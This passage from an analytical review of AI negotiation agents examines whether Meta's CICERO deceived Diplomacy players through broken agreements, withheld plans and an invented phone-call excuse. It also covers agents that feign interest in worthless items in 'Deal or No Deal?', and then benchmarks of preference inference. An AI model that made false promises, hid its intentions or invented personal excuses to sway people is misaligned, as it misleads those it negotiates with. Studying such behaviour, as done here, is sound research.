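The value filter makes omissions of this kind more likely. If CICERO had drafted "Sorry, I can't support you after all", the planner would have predicted a better English defense and given the message a low score. The designers set the filter to apply to only about 15% of messages, those where the choice of message makes a substantial difference. CICERO calculates how the recipient will respond to each candidate message, and its designers deliberately built the filter to hold back information using this calculation. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed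 and Unrevealed Preferences* is therefore not quite right to cite CICERO as an example of how hiding information can emerge in a system without an explicit model of its opponent.

The line "England thinks I'm supporting him" is also relevant to whether CICERO models beliefs, because it correctly describes another player's false belief, much like the right answer about Sally and the marble. But human players who conspire often send each other such reports, and a dialogue model trained on their messages could write the line without tracking what England believes.

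The messages and final orders are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, because they do not record what CICERO was planning when it wrote each message. A researcher would also need CICERO's intents at each step, which Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded in their own games. The promise was sincere when made if CICERO's intent at the time was to support England, and insincere if its intent was to attack, in the only sense of "intent" that CICERO's design provides.

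### Agreements that CICERO did not keep

The other broken agreements are easier to explain because they cover several turns. Players who agree to keep an area empty or not to attack each other normally mean the agreement to last. But CICERO's planner chooses moves only for the current turn. Its intents for later turns come from a model that imitates people, who usually keep a peace for a while after agreeing to it. CICERO can therefore base a friendly message on an overly cooperative forecast of its own behavior.

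The planner is then free to ignore that forecast. Suppose that in the spring France agrees with England to keep the Channel empty. In the fall, the model of human play gives a probability of 0.9 that a player in France's position will stay out and 0.1 that it will enter. CICERO picks the orders with the highest expected score plus 0.003 times the logarithm of this probability. The agreement thus favors staying out by only

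0.003 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) = 0.003 × ln 9 ≈ 0.0066

of the total score. An average player's share of the score is about 0.143, so CICERO will break the agreement to improve its prospects by less than 5% of that share. By contrast, for a partner with a λ of 0.1, entering the Channel would have to be worth about 0.22 more before the planner considered it as likely as staying out.

This route best fits the agreement between Austria and Russia, and probably the one about the empty area. In both cases, CICERO could have written a sincere message for the current turn, then abandoned the agreement when it later calculated that an attack was better. The published description does not show how long after the agreements the reversals came, so CICERO could also have replanned within a single turn. CICERO's proposal to Germany for an attack on England shows that it had turned against England, but the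 proposal alone does not break the agreement about the empty area if that agreement was only a promise to keep units out of certain provinces.

Park and colleagues count both cases as failures of honesty because they think an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then upheld. *We need to talk about Cicero* objects that this would make every justified change of plan dishonest. Someone who accepts a job in another city may have to disappoint a future housemate without having deceived anyone. The objection is sound, but it only partly defends CICERO. *We need to talk about Cicero* also contrasts telling the housemate right away with saying nothing for weeks, and notes that CICERO never gave such a warning.

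After the attack, the Russian player asked why CICERO had stabbed them and said that Austria now looked like a threat to everyone. CICERO answered that "to be honest" it had expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. Park and colleagues present this as CICERO explaining its deception, but the answer may have been unrelated to the real reason for the attack. Brown and colleagues report that the dialogue model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of actions. They trained a classifier to catch false justifications, using invented endings to phrases such as "I moved to the English Channel because...".

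Researchers could test the explanation by running the planner on the position before the attack. If it predicted that Russia would probably attack Austria, the explanation would at least match something in CICERO's calculations. If it predicted peace, the dialogue model had made up a human-sounding reason. By the usual definition, a made-up reason is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. The philosopher Roy Sorensen, whom Park and colleagues cite, defines lying more broadly as asserting what one does not believe. That would cover an explanation given without regard to the real reason, if CICERO can assert things at all.

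### The phone call

CICERO's false message about being on the phone with a girlfriend had a different cause. An outage had kept CICERO out of the game for ten minutes, and Emily Dinan, one of its designers, later posted the exchange on Twitter as a joke. The dialogue model had learned from the messages of webDiplomacy players, who talk about their lives and may well mention a phone call after being silent. It received no information about the outage.

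Brown and colleagues report that the model tended to invent facts about its personal life, other games and problems with the website. They blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "previous game" and "internet", which they collected from games between copies of CICERO. The list evidently didn't block the excuse for being absent, probably because copies of CICERO playing one another had few occasions to ask where a player had been.

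Park and colleagues suggest the message may have helped CICERO by making the other player trust it as a person with a girlfriend. In an appendix to the preprint, they go further and explain the message by CICERO's goal of winning through building trust. They draw on functionalism, the view that whether a system has a belief or goal depends on the roles its states play, not on what it is made of. If attributing a goal to CICERO explains its behavior particularly well, that is a reason to think it has the goal.

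But a simpler explanation is that CICERO was imitating human small talk, which would produce the same excuse even if CICERO had nothing to gain from it. The value filter accounts only for how a message changes the recipient's orders this turn, and an excuse about a phone call would probably change them very little. CICERO has no other way to favor messages that build trust.

Whether CICERO's excuse counts as deception depends on small differences in the wording of the definition. In their preprint, Park and colleagues include imitating text among the aims that can lead an AI system to produce false beliefs, so the excuse fits easily. In the journal version, they replace this aim with "other strategic goals", which fits the excuse less well. Under the intention-based definition, the excuse counts only if CICERO sent it to influence the other player's decision. The excuse was false, but the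 records give no sign that any part of CICERO represented it as false.

The excuse also supported players' belief that CICERO was human. If anyone intended them to believe this, it was the researchers, who were testing whether CICERO could pass as a person. In the supplement, they discuss the danger of conversational agents that manipulate people, and mention rules that would require commercial and political bots to identify themselves.

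### Meta's response and the defense of bluffing

CICERO's designers gave their explanation before Park and colleagues published, when they answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official on December 8, 2022. One of them, signing as AM, wrote that CICERO may change its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on the project, wrote that CICERO only ever "lied" by accident. He said one could see that it meant its messages when it sent them and then changed its plan.

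Goff's account has some weight because he had watched CICERO's plans as it played, whereas readers of the transcripts have only its messages and moves. But he describes only changes of plan, and the *Science* paper acknowledges that some messages contradicted CICERO's plans from the start. His account also doesn't explain why CICERO failed to tell players when its plans had changed.

Park and colleagues say in an Alignment Forum summary of their paper that Meta's claims about CICERO's honesty are false. When the news agency AFP asked Meta about the paper in 2024, the company did not dispute that CICERO had deceived players. It replied that CICERO was purely a research project, with models trained only to play Diplomacy, and that Meta had no plans to use the research in its products.

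That reply is close to a common defense of CICERO, that misleading people is part of the game. The argument is that the rules allow players to say anything and every player knows this, so lying is no more dishonest than bluffing in poker. *We need to talk about Cicero* calls lying in such a game at worst banal and at best rational. The defense works well for promises about Belgium but less well for the phone call, since players who agree to be lied to about armies have not necessarily agreed to be misled about whether they are talking to a person. It also does not address the main complaint of Park and colleagues, which is less about the players than about a company that tried to build an honest system, announced that it had largely succeeded, and missed these cases.

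How serious that failure was depends on how often it happened. Park and colleagues searched for examples and did not measure a rate, so their evidence shows that CICERO sometimes misled players but does not refute the claim that it was "largely honest". In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues studied, CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than people did. The preprint's description of CICERO as an "expert liar" is therefore hard to justify, although one false promise at the right moment can do a lot of damage.

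CICERO could mislead players without any training in deception, because it had learned to attack when attacking was to its advantage and to write friendly messages as people do, and its designers had added a filter to keep it from giving its plans away. The self-play that trained its planner contained no messages, and its dialogue model learned to imitate people, so CICERO never had the chance to try a lie, win because of it and become more likely to lie again. Park and colleagues conclude that CICERO learned to deceive, and *We need to talk about Cicero* suggests that it exploited a loosely worded rule against backstabbing. Both descriptions wrongly suggest that training rewarded CICERO for lies that worked.

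### Making broken agreements costly

CICERO's designers tried to make its messages match its plans. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* compares two other ways to prevent deception, using small games. The first trains the sender with an objective that gives it no credit for influencing the other agent. The second, shielding, uses the test for intentional deception to rule out deceptive policies. In one game, both methods led the sender to the best honest policy, while a sender trained without either became deceptive. In another, the sender could gain only by influencing the other agent, so it could not learn anything with the first method, but shielding still led it to the best honest policy. Diplomacy resembles the second game because players negotiate to influence one another.

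Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tried a method that doesn't require testing an agent's intentions. They announced it on December 6, two weeks after Meta announced CICERO. Their agents agree on contracts that rule out certain orders. When an agent breaks a contract, everyone affected can see it from the orders, without interpreting messages or guessing what the agent had planned.

Kramár and colleagues tested different ways of breaking and enforcing these contracts. A Simple Deviator agrees to a contract and then ignores it when choosing its orders. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and looks for the orders that best exploit this. The Conditional Deviator gained much more from breaking contracts than the Simple Deviator did.

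The researchers then added agents that respond to a breach. Some refuse to make agreements with the offender for the rest of the game. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, also choose orders that reduce the offender's prospects, even when this somewhat hurts their own. Sanctions reduced the advantage of breaking contracts more than refusals did.

The Learned Deviator, the agent that still came out slightly ahead, kept more than 99.7% of its contracts. It broke the rest mostly late in the game, when it had a lot to gain and the other players had little chance to retaliate.

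Sanctions deter an agent less when few turns remain. Suppose breaking a contract gains an agent 2 points, and the sanctions take away half a point on each remaining turn. The agent loses 3 points overall if it breaks the contract with ten turns left, but gains half a point if it does so with three left. CICERO's league games had a similar weakness, since everyone knew they would end by 1908.

Sanctions also do not distinguish between dishonesty and a change of plan. An agent that sincerely agrees to a contract and later finds a better move receives the same punishment as one that never meant to keep it. Sanctions therefore avoid the dispute about what CICERO intended, but they address only broken promises, not misleading omissions or an invented phone call. It is also much harder to tell whether someone has broken an agreement made in ordinary English, as the disagreements between experts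 and software in Wongkamjan and colleagues' study show.

Punishment alone would probably not have made CICERO more reliable. Its planner does not account for how a move affects later relationships, so CICERO might have lost more often against Sanctioning Agents and still broken its agreements whenever another move looked slightly better. The Learned Deviator kept its contracts because Kramár and colleagues had tuned it against agents that punished breaches. CICERO would need similar training in games where players remember its promises.

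## Inferring what the other side wants from its offers

A bargainer that hides what it wants is harder to catch than an agent that breaks a contract. It may mislead the other side only through its offers, without making any promises or false statements. The other side still has to learn from those offers, because they are often the best evidence of what the bargainer wants.

### Learning from one offer at a time

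Suppose a supplier is negotiating with a buyer whose top priority is either a low price or fast delivery, and the supplier considers the two equally likely. The buyer's first offer gives way on delivery by accepting a later date. The supplier thinks a price-first buyer would do this with a probability of 0.8 and a delivery-first buyer with a probability of 0.3. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the buyer is price-first is now

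(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If the buyer gives way on delivery again, the supplier repeats the calculation starting from 0.73 and gets 0.88. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of 0.8 to 0.3. If both kinds of buyer made such offers equally often, the supplier would learn nothing from them.

Finding those two probabilities is the hard part. Konishi and colleagues do it by assuming that negotiators start by demanding a lot and gradually settle for less. An early offer is therefore evidence for any set of preferences under which the offer would be worth a lot to the party making it. They also use a language model to turn remarks into evidence. In their formula, the probability that a party calls an issue important is that issue's share of the party's total weight. The employer in the earlier salary example, who puts a weight of 60 on salary and 40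 on days at home, would stress salary with a probability of 0.6, while an employer with the opposite weights would do so with a probability of 0.4. The method multiplies the evidence from remarks by the evidence from offers.

Konishi and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 in a six-party negotiation over a sports facility. The mean squared error in the estimated preferences was 189 with offers alone and 159 with offers and words. Simply asking GPT-4.1 to estimate the preferences gave an error of 163, so the formal method was only slightly better. For one party, the mayor, adding words raised the error from 112 to 159. The method assumes that what people say is broadly truthful, and Konishi and colleagues leave bluffing to future work.

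*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) applies the same idea to CaSiNo, a collection of conversations in which pairs of people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person privately ranks the three items, so there are six possible rankings. At every turn, a language model scores how well the conversation fits each ranking, and the program updates the six probabilities.

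Cui and Lin measure the errors with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the six probabilities and the truth, with the correct ranking counted as 1 and the others as 0. Lower scores are better, and giving every ranking a probability of one-sixth scores 0.139. Their program scored 0.085, and a model they trained to imitate it scored 0.114. They also asked a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, for the ranking five times and treated its answers as votes. This scored 0.194, worse than giving every ranking the same probability, because the votes often gave a high probability to a wrong ranking.

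The supplier's calculation counts each offer once. Cui and Lin's program instead rescores the whole conversation at every turn, because scoring each message separately gave worse results than assuming equal odds. Early remarks therefore count many times, which could make the program overconfident. The imitating model was overconfident: its average confidence was about 73%, but the ranking it rated most likely was correct only 52% of the time.

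### When the buyer may be pretending

A buyer that cares most about fast delivery has a reason to act as if it cares most about price. If the supplier believes this, the buyer can later give up its demand for a low price in return for fast delivery, and the supplier will think it has won a large concession. Offering to accept a late delivery date hurts the buyer only if the supplier takes the offer.

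Suppose the supplier thinks half of delivery-first buyers imitate price-first ones. A delivery-first buyer will then give way on delivery with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and the first offer supports price-first with a probability of only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.55), or 0.59. If buyers who pretend keep it up throughout, the probabilities develop like this:

| Delivery-first buyers who pretend | Probability of price-first after one offer | After two offers | After very many offers |
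| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | Nearly 1 |
| Half | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With enough further offers, the seller can rule out delivery-first buyers who bargain honestly, but never those who pretend to put price first, because their offers are identical to those of a real price-first buyer.

To choose a row of the table, the supplier has to consider what the buyer wants it to believe. The buyer has a good reason to pretend if it expects the supplier to jump to 0.73, but no reason if it thinks the supplier ignores such hints. The supplier is then reasoning about what the buyer thinks the supplier believes, like the second-order agents that de Weerd and colleagues built.

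As in Diplomacy, an agent can use records of past behavior instead of this reasoning until circumstances change. If 55% of delivery-first buyers in its records opened by giving way on delivery, the supplier could use that figure. But if buyers learned that the supplier can now tell from their stock levels how urgently they need the goods, they would no longer gain by pretending they could wait. An offer to wait would then be stronger evidence than the old records suggest that the buyer doesn't put delivery first.

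The supplier can also call the bluff by accepting the late date and seeing whether the buyer backs out. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026) describes a test in which similar caution helps. Models negotiate right of way with another road user that, at the hardest level, may give a false signal and reverse it once the model acts on it. At this level, DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 0.90 to 0.60 and a smaller Qwen3 model's fell from 0.90 to 0.40, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near 1.00, apparently because it waited until the other side had committed. A driver could get the same result by following the rule "never move first", without thinking about why anyone would feint, though *Self-Driving Negotiator* treats it as reasoning about intentions.

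### Feigned interest in "Deal or No Deal?"

Early negotiating agents also learned to pretend. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), pairs of people divided five to seven books, hats and balls by typing messages to each other. Each person had a private value for each kind of item, and the whole collection was worth 10 points to each person. If they did not agree on a split, both got nothing.

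The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations and trained a small neural network to continue them word by word, given one side's values. The network wrote fluent English but compromised too easily, so they improved it in two ways. First, they used reinforcement learning, in which the network negotiated against a fixed copy of the original and became more likely to use words that had led to high scores. (When both sides kept learning, they drifted away from human language.) Second, they had the agent plan each message by drafting ten candidates, simulating five ways the rest of the conversation might go after each one, and sending the candidate with the best average score.

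With both improvements, the agent beat the original network by 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people it scored 4.6 to their 4.2, but only 57% of those negotiations ended in a deal, because people often walked away when it kept repeating its demands. The original network had scored 4.7 against people, so the tougher agent lowered its partners' scores without raising its own.

Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which their agents pretended to want something worthless and gave it up later. In the example they print, the two hats are worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball are worth nothing to it. The agent first offers the human the ball and asks for everything else. The human refuses and falsely says the ball won't give them anything, though it is worth 2 points to them. The agent then says it needs the hats and the human can have the rest. The human agrees, so the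 agent gets the maximum 10 points and the human gets 6.

"Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues" states that deceit "requires hypothesising the other agent's beliefs" and that its agents learned to deceive without any explicit human design. The agents did learn the tactic, but that doesn't show they modeled beliefs. The network has no separate estimate of what its partner wants or thinks. When it simulates the rest of a conversation, it generates both sides' words from the conversation so far and the values it places on the items. To feign interest successfully, it needs only policy prediction, which here means learning that asking for more and then backing down tends to be followed by "deal".

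The agents also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which supports this explanation. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network had learned from human conversations that "I agree" usually comes near the end and rarely leads to more haggling, so the agents used the phrase to get their offers accepted. Human partners found this frustrating. An agent that understood what its partner would think of "I agree" followed by a new demand would probably have avoided it.

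The printed example also doesn't show that pretending helped, because the human might have accepted the final split if the agent had proposed it at the start. A better test would sometimes tell the agent that its partner can see its values. An agent that models beliefs should then stop pretending to want the books, since its partner wouldn't believe it, while an agent that has only learned that pretending tends to work would probably keep doing it. Current language models can be told this, but the 2017 agents had no way of receiving such information.

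### Frozen transcripts and 2,880 questions

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how well language models work out a partner's real preferences. They created 40 scenarios, each an employment offer or a supplier contract with five issues and five options per issue. Each side had a private scoring table worth up to 100 points. Because the researchers wrote the tables, they knew each side's top priority and could calculate the value of all 3,125 possible deals in each scenario.

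Agents from two model families played each scenario four times, for 160 negotiations in total. The families swapped roles, and in half of the negotiations the agents were allowed to misrepresent their priorities. The study does not name the two families or the single model that later answered all the questions about the transcripts, so outsiders can't tell whether the results apply to the strongest models of 2026.

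The agents agreed in 96.2% of the negotiations, but only 0.7% of their deals were on the Pareto frontier. Each scenario included one issue on which both sides wanted the same option, and the agents missed that option in 76.6% of their deals. A deal drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would miss it about 75% of the time. The agents' deals lost 20.5% of the total value available, slightly less than the 24.1% lost by a random acceptable deal. The losses were about the same whether or not the agents were allowed to mislead each other.

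To find out what the agents had understood, Li and colleagues froze the transcripts and asked a model 2,880 questions about them, nine for each side of each negotiation. Each question changed one factor and left the partner's offers as they were. Eight of the nine asked about the partner's preferences:

| What the model received | Correct about the partner's top priority |
| --- | --- |
| The transcript, as one of the negotiators | 51.2% |
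| The transcript, as an outsider | 53.8% |
| As an outsider whose payoffs match the partner's | 66.6% |
| As an outsider whose payoffs oppose the partner's | 51.6% |
| With the partner's messages reworded to sound assertive | 52.5% |
| With the partner's messages reworded to sound accommodating | 47.2% |
| With the partner described as senior | 52.8% |
| With the partner described as junior | 52.8% |

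Guessing at random would be right 20% of the time, so the model did get some information from the transcripts. But its accuracy changed by 15 points when the researchers changed only its own payoffs, which contain no information about the partner. It seems to have inferred the partner's preferences partly from its own payoffs, so when the two happened to match, its accuracy overstated how well it interpreted the offers. Rewording the messages changed accuracy by only about 5 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior did not change it at all.

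This kind of projection would affect the starting odds in the supplier's calculation. Someone who knows nothing about a buyer might reasonably treat their own tastes as weak evidence of the buyer's. That is a bad guess in these scenarios, because the two sides always have different top priorities. This is probably also why opposing payoffs lowered accuracy so little, since the negotiators' own payoffs already pointed to the wrong answer.

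Projection can't explain every mistake, though. The model's estimates of its partner's reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points. In every scenario, both sides' reservation values were 30% of the maximum, so an agent that projected its own value onto its partner would have been right.

For the ninth question, the agent had to say what its partner believed the agent's top priority was. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. For instance, a supplier might care most about payment terms but talk mainly about order size, leading the buyer to conclude that order size is the supplier's top priority. If the supplier answers "order size" when asked what the buyer thinks, it has correctly identified the buyer's mistaken belief.

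An assumption that the partner can see the truth doesn't fully explain this result. An agent that always named its own real priority would have matched the partner's belief 51.2% of the time. The agent's answers matched it 72.5% of the time, so at least 21.3 of those points must come from cases in which the partner was mistaken. These made up 48.8% of all cases, which means the agent's answers matched at least 44% of the partner's false beliefs.

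Li and colleagues give a simpler explanation for this result than good belief modeling. Both answers may come from the conversation itself. If a transcript is full of remarks about order size, a model will name order size whether it is asked what the supplier wants or what the buyer thinks the supplier wants. This explanation is hard to rule out because the same model answered for both sides, so some of the 72.5% may just reflect one model giving similar answers to both questions. A fairer test would use one model to state the buyer's belief and a different one to predict it.

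The 51.2% is also hard to judge because the researchers compared it with random guessing but not with what an ideal reader could infer from the transcripts. Some agents may have hidden their priorities well. The researchers acknowledge that the model's answers may differ from whatever guided the agents' offers, and that their scenarios are tidier than real negotiations. The 15-point effect is better supported because it appeared in all four combinations of model family and role, ranging from 13.8 to 17.5 points, although the same model gave the answers each time.

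### Deal rates, prices and hidden preferences

Most negotiation benchmarks measure the outcome. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgoraBench, in which language models buy and sell products such as cameras in nine kinds of market, including monopolies and markets where either side may lie. The buyer's score combines how far the price it paid was below its maximum, how far it moved the seller's asking price, and how closely the product matches what it wanted. The researchers weighted these three measures using the judgments of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations.

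None of these measures shows whether the buyer worked out anything about the seller. In one market, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $445 for a camera when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when it made the first offer itself. The opening offer changed the final price even though the buyer understood the seller no better. The models tested are also old. Among them, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best average score and GPT-3.5 Turbo closed the most deals.

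Newer models do well on some outcome measures and badly on others. *PieArena* (2026), which uses scenarios from business-school negotiation courses, found that several AI agents matched or outperformed top students. In tests by Microsoft, agents including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nearly all their tasks, but most gave the other side almost all of the available gain when buying products. These results don't show what the agents had inferred about their partners.

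The benchmark *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests inference directly by asking models about 395 of the CaSiNo conversations. The questions cover what each person wants, what each thinks the other wants, and what each message is meant to achieve. GPT-4 got a person's full ranking of the items right 63% of the time and the other person's belief about it 58% of the time, while people scored 91% on both. GPT-4 answered every belief question correctly in only 14% of conversations, compared with 75% for people. The 2026 results in *CoSToM* are weak evidence about today's best models because they come from two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which scored between 20% and 27% on beliefs before any adjustment.

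The belief questions are also easier to answer without theory of mind than they appear. Five graduate students wrote the correct answers by reading the conversations and noting which preferences each person had revealed. In the example Chan and colleagues print, what the first person believes about the second always matches what the second appears to want, so a model could answer the belief question by identifying the second person's preferences. Nobody in that example holds a false belief, so it can't show whether a model is tracking what someone believes or only what was said. Chan and colleagues also point out that the models only observe the negotiations.

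Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, measure both outcomes and inference. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, a language model negotiates a single price with a simulated partner. The partner has a hidden reservation value, a hidden degree of urgency and a hidden stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. In each round the model has to estimate all three. The researchers tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each, along with simple programs that always concede a fixed share of the remaining distance to their limit. These are some of the results:

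| Negotiator | Deals reached when one was possible | Share of the possible gain | Error about the partner's hidden traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60% | 0.212 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0.251 |
| Program that concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 39% | Not applicable |

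The deal rate is almost useless as a measure of inference, since a program that ignores its partner can reach 99.9%. The share of the gain is a better measure of bargaining, but it does not track inference closely. Grok 4.20 modeled its partners most accurately but got only a middling share of the gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro understood its partners less well than GPT-4o-mini did, yet its share was more than three times as large. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise describes agents that often knew their partner's preferences well before the negotiation ended but made little use of them to find trades.

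The models in TERMS-Bench also failed to learn as a negotiation went on. Every leading model's error about its partner stayed level or rose over ten rounds, mainly because of mistakes about the partner's stance. A Bayesian learner with the right probabilities should, on average, get closer to the truth with each new piece of evidence, as in the earlier supplier example, where one more offer raised the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The models' error may have failed to fall partly because easy negotiations end early and leave the harder ones in the later rounds.

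## Whether agents use what they know about the other side

Predicting a partner accurately helps an agent only if the prediction changes what the agent does. Riemer and colleagues call predicting a partner literal theory of mind and adapting to it functional theory of mind. They measure adaptation by regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and what the best possible response to that partner would have earned.

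To connect the model's predictions with its moves, they also calculate the regret of an imaginary agent that always plays the best reply to those predictions. The largest Llama 2 model fell 0.97 points per round short in Rock, Paper, Scissors, but would have fallen only 0.05 short by playing this way. Nearly all of its regret therefore came from how it chose its moves after making its predictions. In early trials, common open models chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. That is the safest policy against an unknown opponent, but it ignores what a player has learned about an opponent that always plays rock. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this a gap between knowing and doing.

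Low regret would not show that an agent models anyone's mind, because the simple program in the same experiment did well by tracking which of its moves had worked well. High regret is more informative, because it shows that the agent did not use a prediction it was able to make.

This kind of failure is harder to spot in bargaining, where giving a partner what it wants can look like understanding. In the earlier salary example, suppose the candidate has no other job offer, and the candidate's agent correctly works out that the employer cares most about salary. The agent could write, "I know salary matters most to you, so I can accept the low one," and then split the difference on days at home. Or it could accept the low salary only in return for four days at home.

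| Deal | Points for the candidate | Points for the employer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Low salary, two days at home | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Low salary, four days at home | 60 | 60 | 120 |

With the first message, the agent names the employer's priority and acts on it, and their combined score is higher than if the two sides had met halfway. But the candidate ends up 20 points worse off. The deal is on the Pareto frontier, so a test of efficiency would not reveal the mistake. A tester has to check whether the agent got anything in return for its concession.

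### A car sale with the other side's priorities revealed

Romain Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (May 2026). A buyer and a seller, both run by the same language model, negotiate ten terms of a car purchase: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, color, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each side's private utility is a weighted sum over these terms. The weights are random, except that some have a fixed direction (for instance, the buyer always wants a lower price). The researchers report utility on a scale where 0 is an agent's reservation value, set at the worst contract within its permitted range, and 1 is its ideal contract.

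Each of the four conditions had 100 trials. Informed agents received a list that sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible. They were advised to treat the critical items as leverage and never to give away for free what the other side values. The general instructions somewhat conflicted with this advice, because they told every agent that reaching a deal was important.

| Who had a list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Joint welfare | No deal |
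| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had a list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but the seller clearly didn't get the large advantage a skilled bargainer would have taken from the list.

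These averages exclude failed negotiations, which were more common when only the seller was informed. If a failure counts as 0 for both sides, informing only the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's at about 0.56. Joint welfare falls from 0.95 to 0.87, although it still rises to 0.99 when both sides have lists. The failure rates are also noisy, since each comes from only 100 trials, but informing the seller alone appears beneficial only if failures are excluded.

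The informed agents took in the information. Another language model read their reasoning and listed what each agent thought its partner wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the partner's five most important wishes and got the direction right. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time, while informed sellers' accuracy rose more slowly. This accuracy is not very impressive, since the agents had been given their partners' wishes, but it does mean that their poor results were not due to overlooking the list.

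### Measuring what a concession buys

To see what the agents did with their beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues compared each agent's successive offers. For every term f that an agent mentioned when reasoning about its partner, they recorded the direction d the agent thought the partner wanted (+1 for more, −1 for less) and the change Δ in the agent's offer. The size of the concession is

c = Σ max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

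Own gain measures whether the same change also helped the agent on its K most important terms, where θ is the agent's weight on a term:

g = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants a lower price. It cuts its price by 0.2 of the permitted range and delays delivery by 0.3, which suits the seller. Its concession is (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.2. If price and delivery are its two top priorities, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.05. If it had cut the price without changing the delivery date, its own gain would have been −0.1.

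In the experiment, offers that contained a concession typically had an own gain near zero or below. When only one side had a list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. The measure covers one revision at a time, so if a seller cut its price and got a later delivery date in the buyer's next offer, the measure would miss that gain. But if such delayed gains were common, they should have appeared in the sellers' final utilities.

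The final contracts were similarly one-sided. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior did not charge more. Their prices were, on average, within $1,000 of those in deals where the buyer gave way.

In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price was strongly related to the first price anyone proposed and only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. Because the utilities are additive, the side that cares more about price should generally get a better price and concede on other terms. The researchers did not set the opening prices, so the correlation between opening and final prices does not prove that one caused the other.

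They then tried to fix the problem by having each agent fill in a form before every offer, naming something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package that combined them. When both sides had lists, the average distance to the Pareto frontier was 0.053 without the form and 0.058 with it, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each offer was a reasonable trade, but the seller's removed the higher allowance that the buyer wanted in return for the down payment.

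Most of the experiments used Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Informing only a DeepSeek seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016. The form again brought no clear improvement. Both models date from the first half of 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

### Why the information did not help

The agents' beliefs seem to have influenced their offers in the car negotiations, unlike in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Sellers moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted, and giving both sides lists reduced the average distance between deals and the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents used their beliefs to work out what would please the other side, but rarely to ask for something in return.

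Training may have made the agents too accommodating. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that this training could make an agent concede too early even if its reasoning is sound. That would explain why information hurt the seller, since an accommodating agent can please the buyer more effectively when it knows the buyer's wishes. DeepSeek-R1 also fits this explanation, because it accommodated its partner in both roles. Qwen3 fits less well, because its buyers had the same training as its sellers but held back on what they thought the seller wanted. Perhaps the model has learned to imitate obliging salespeople and customers who haggle. The instruction to reach a deal, rather than training, could also have produced some of the concessions.

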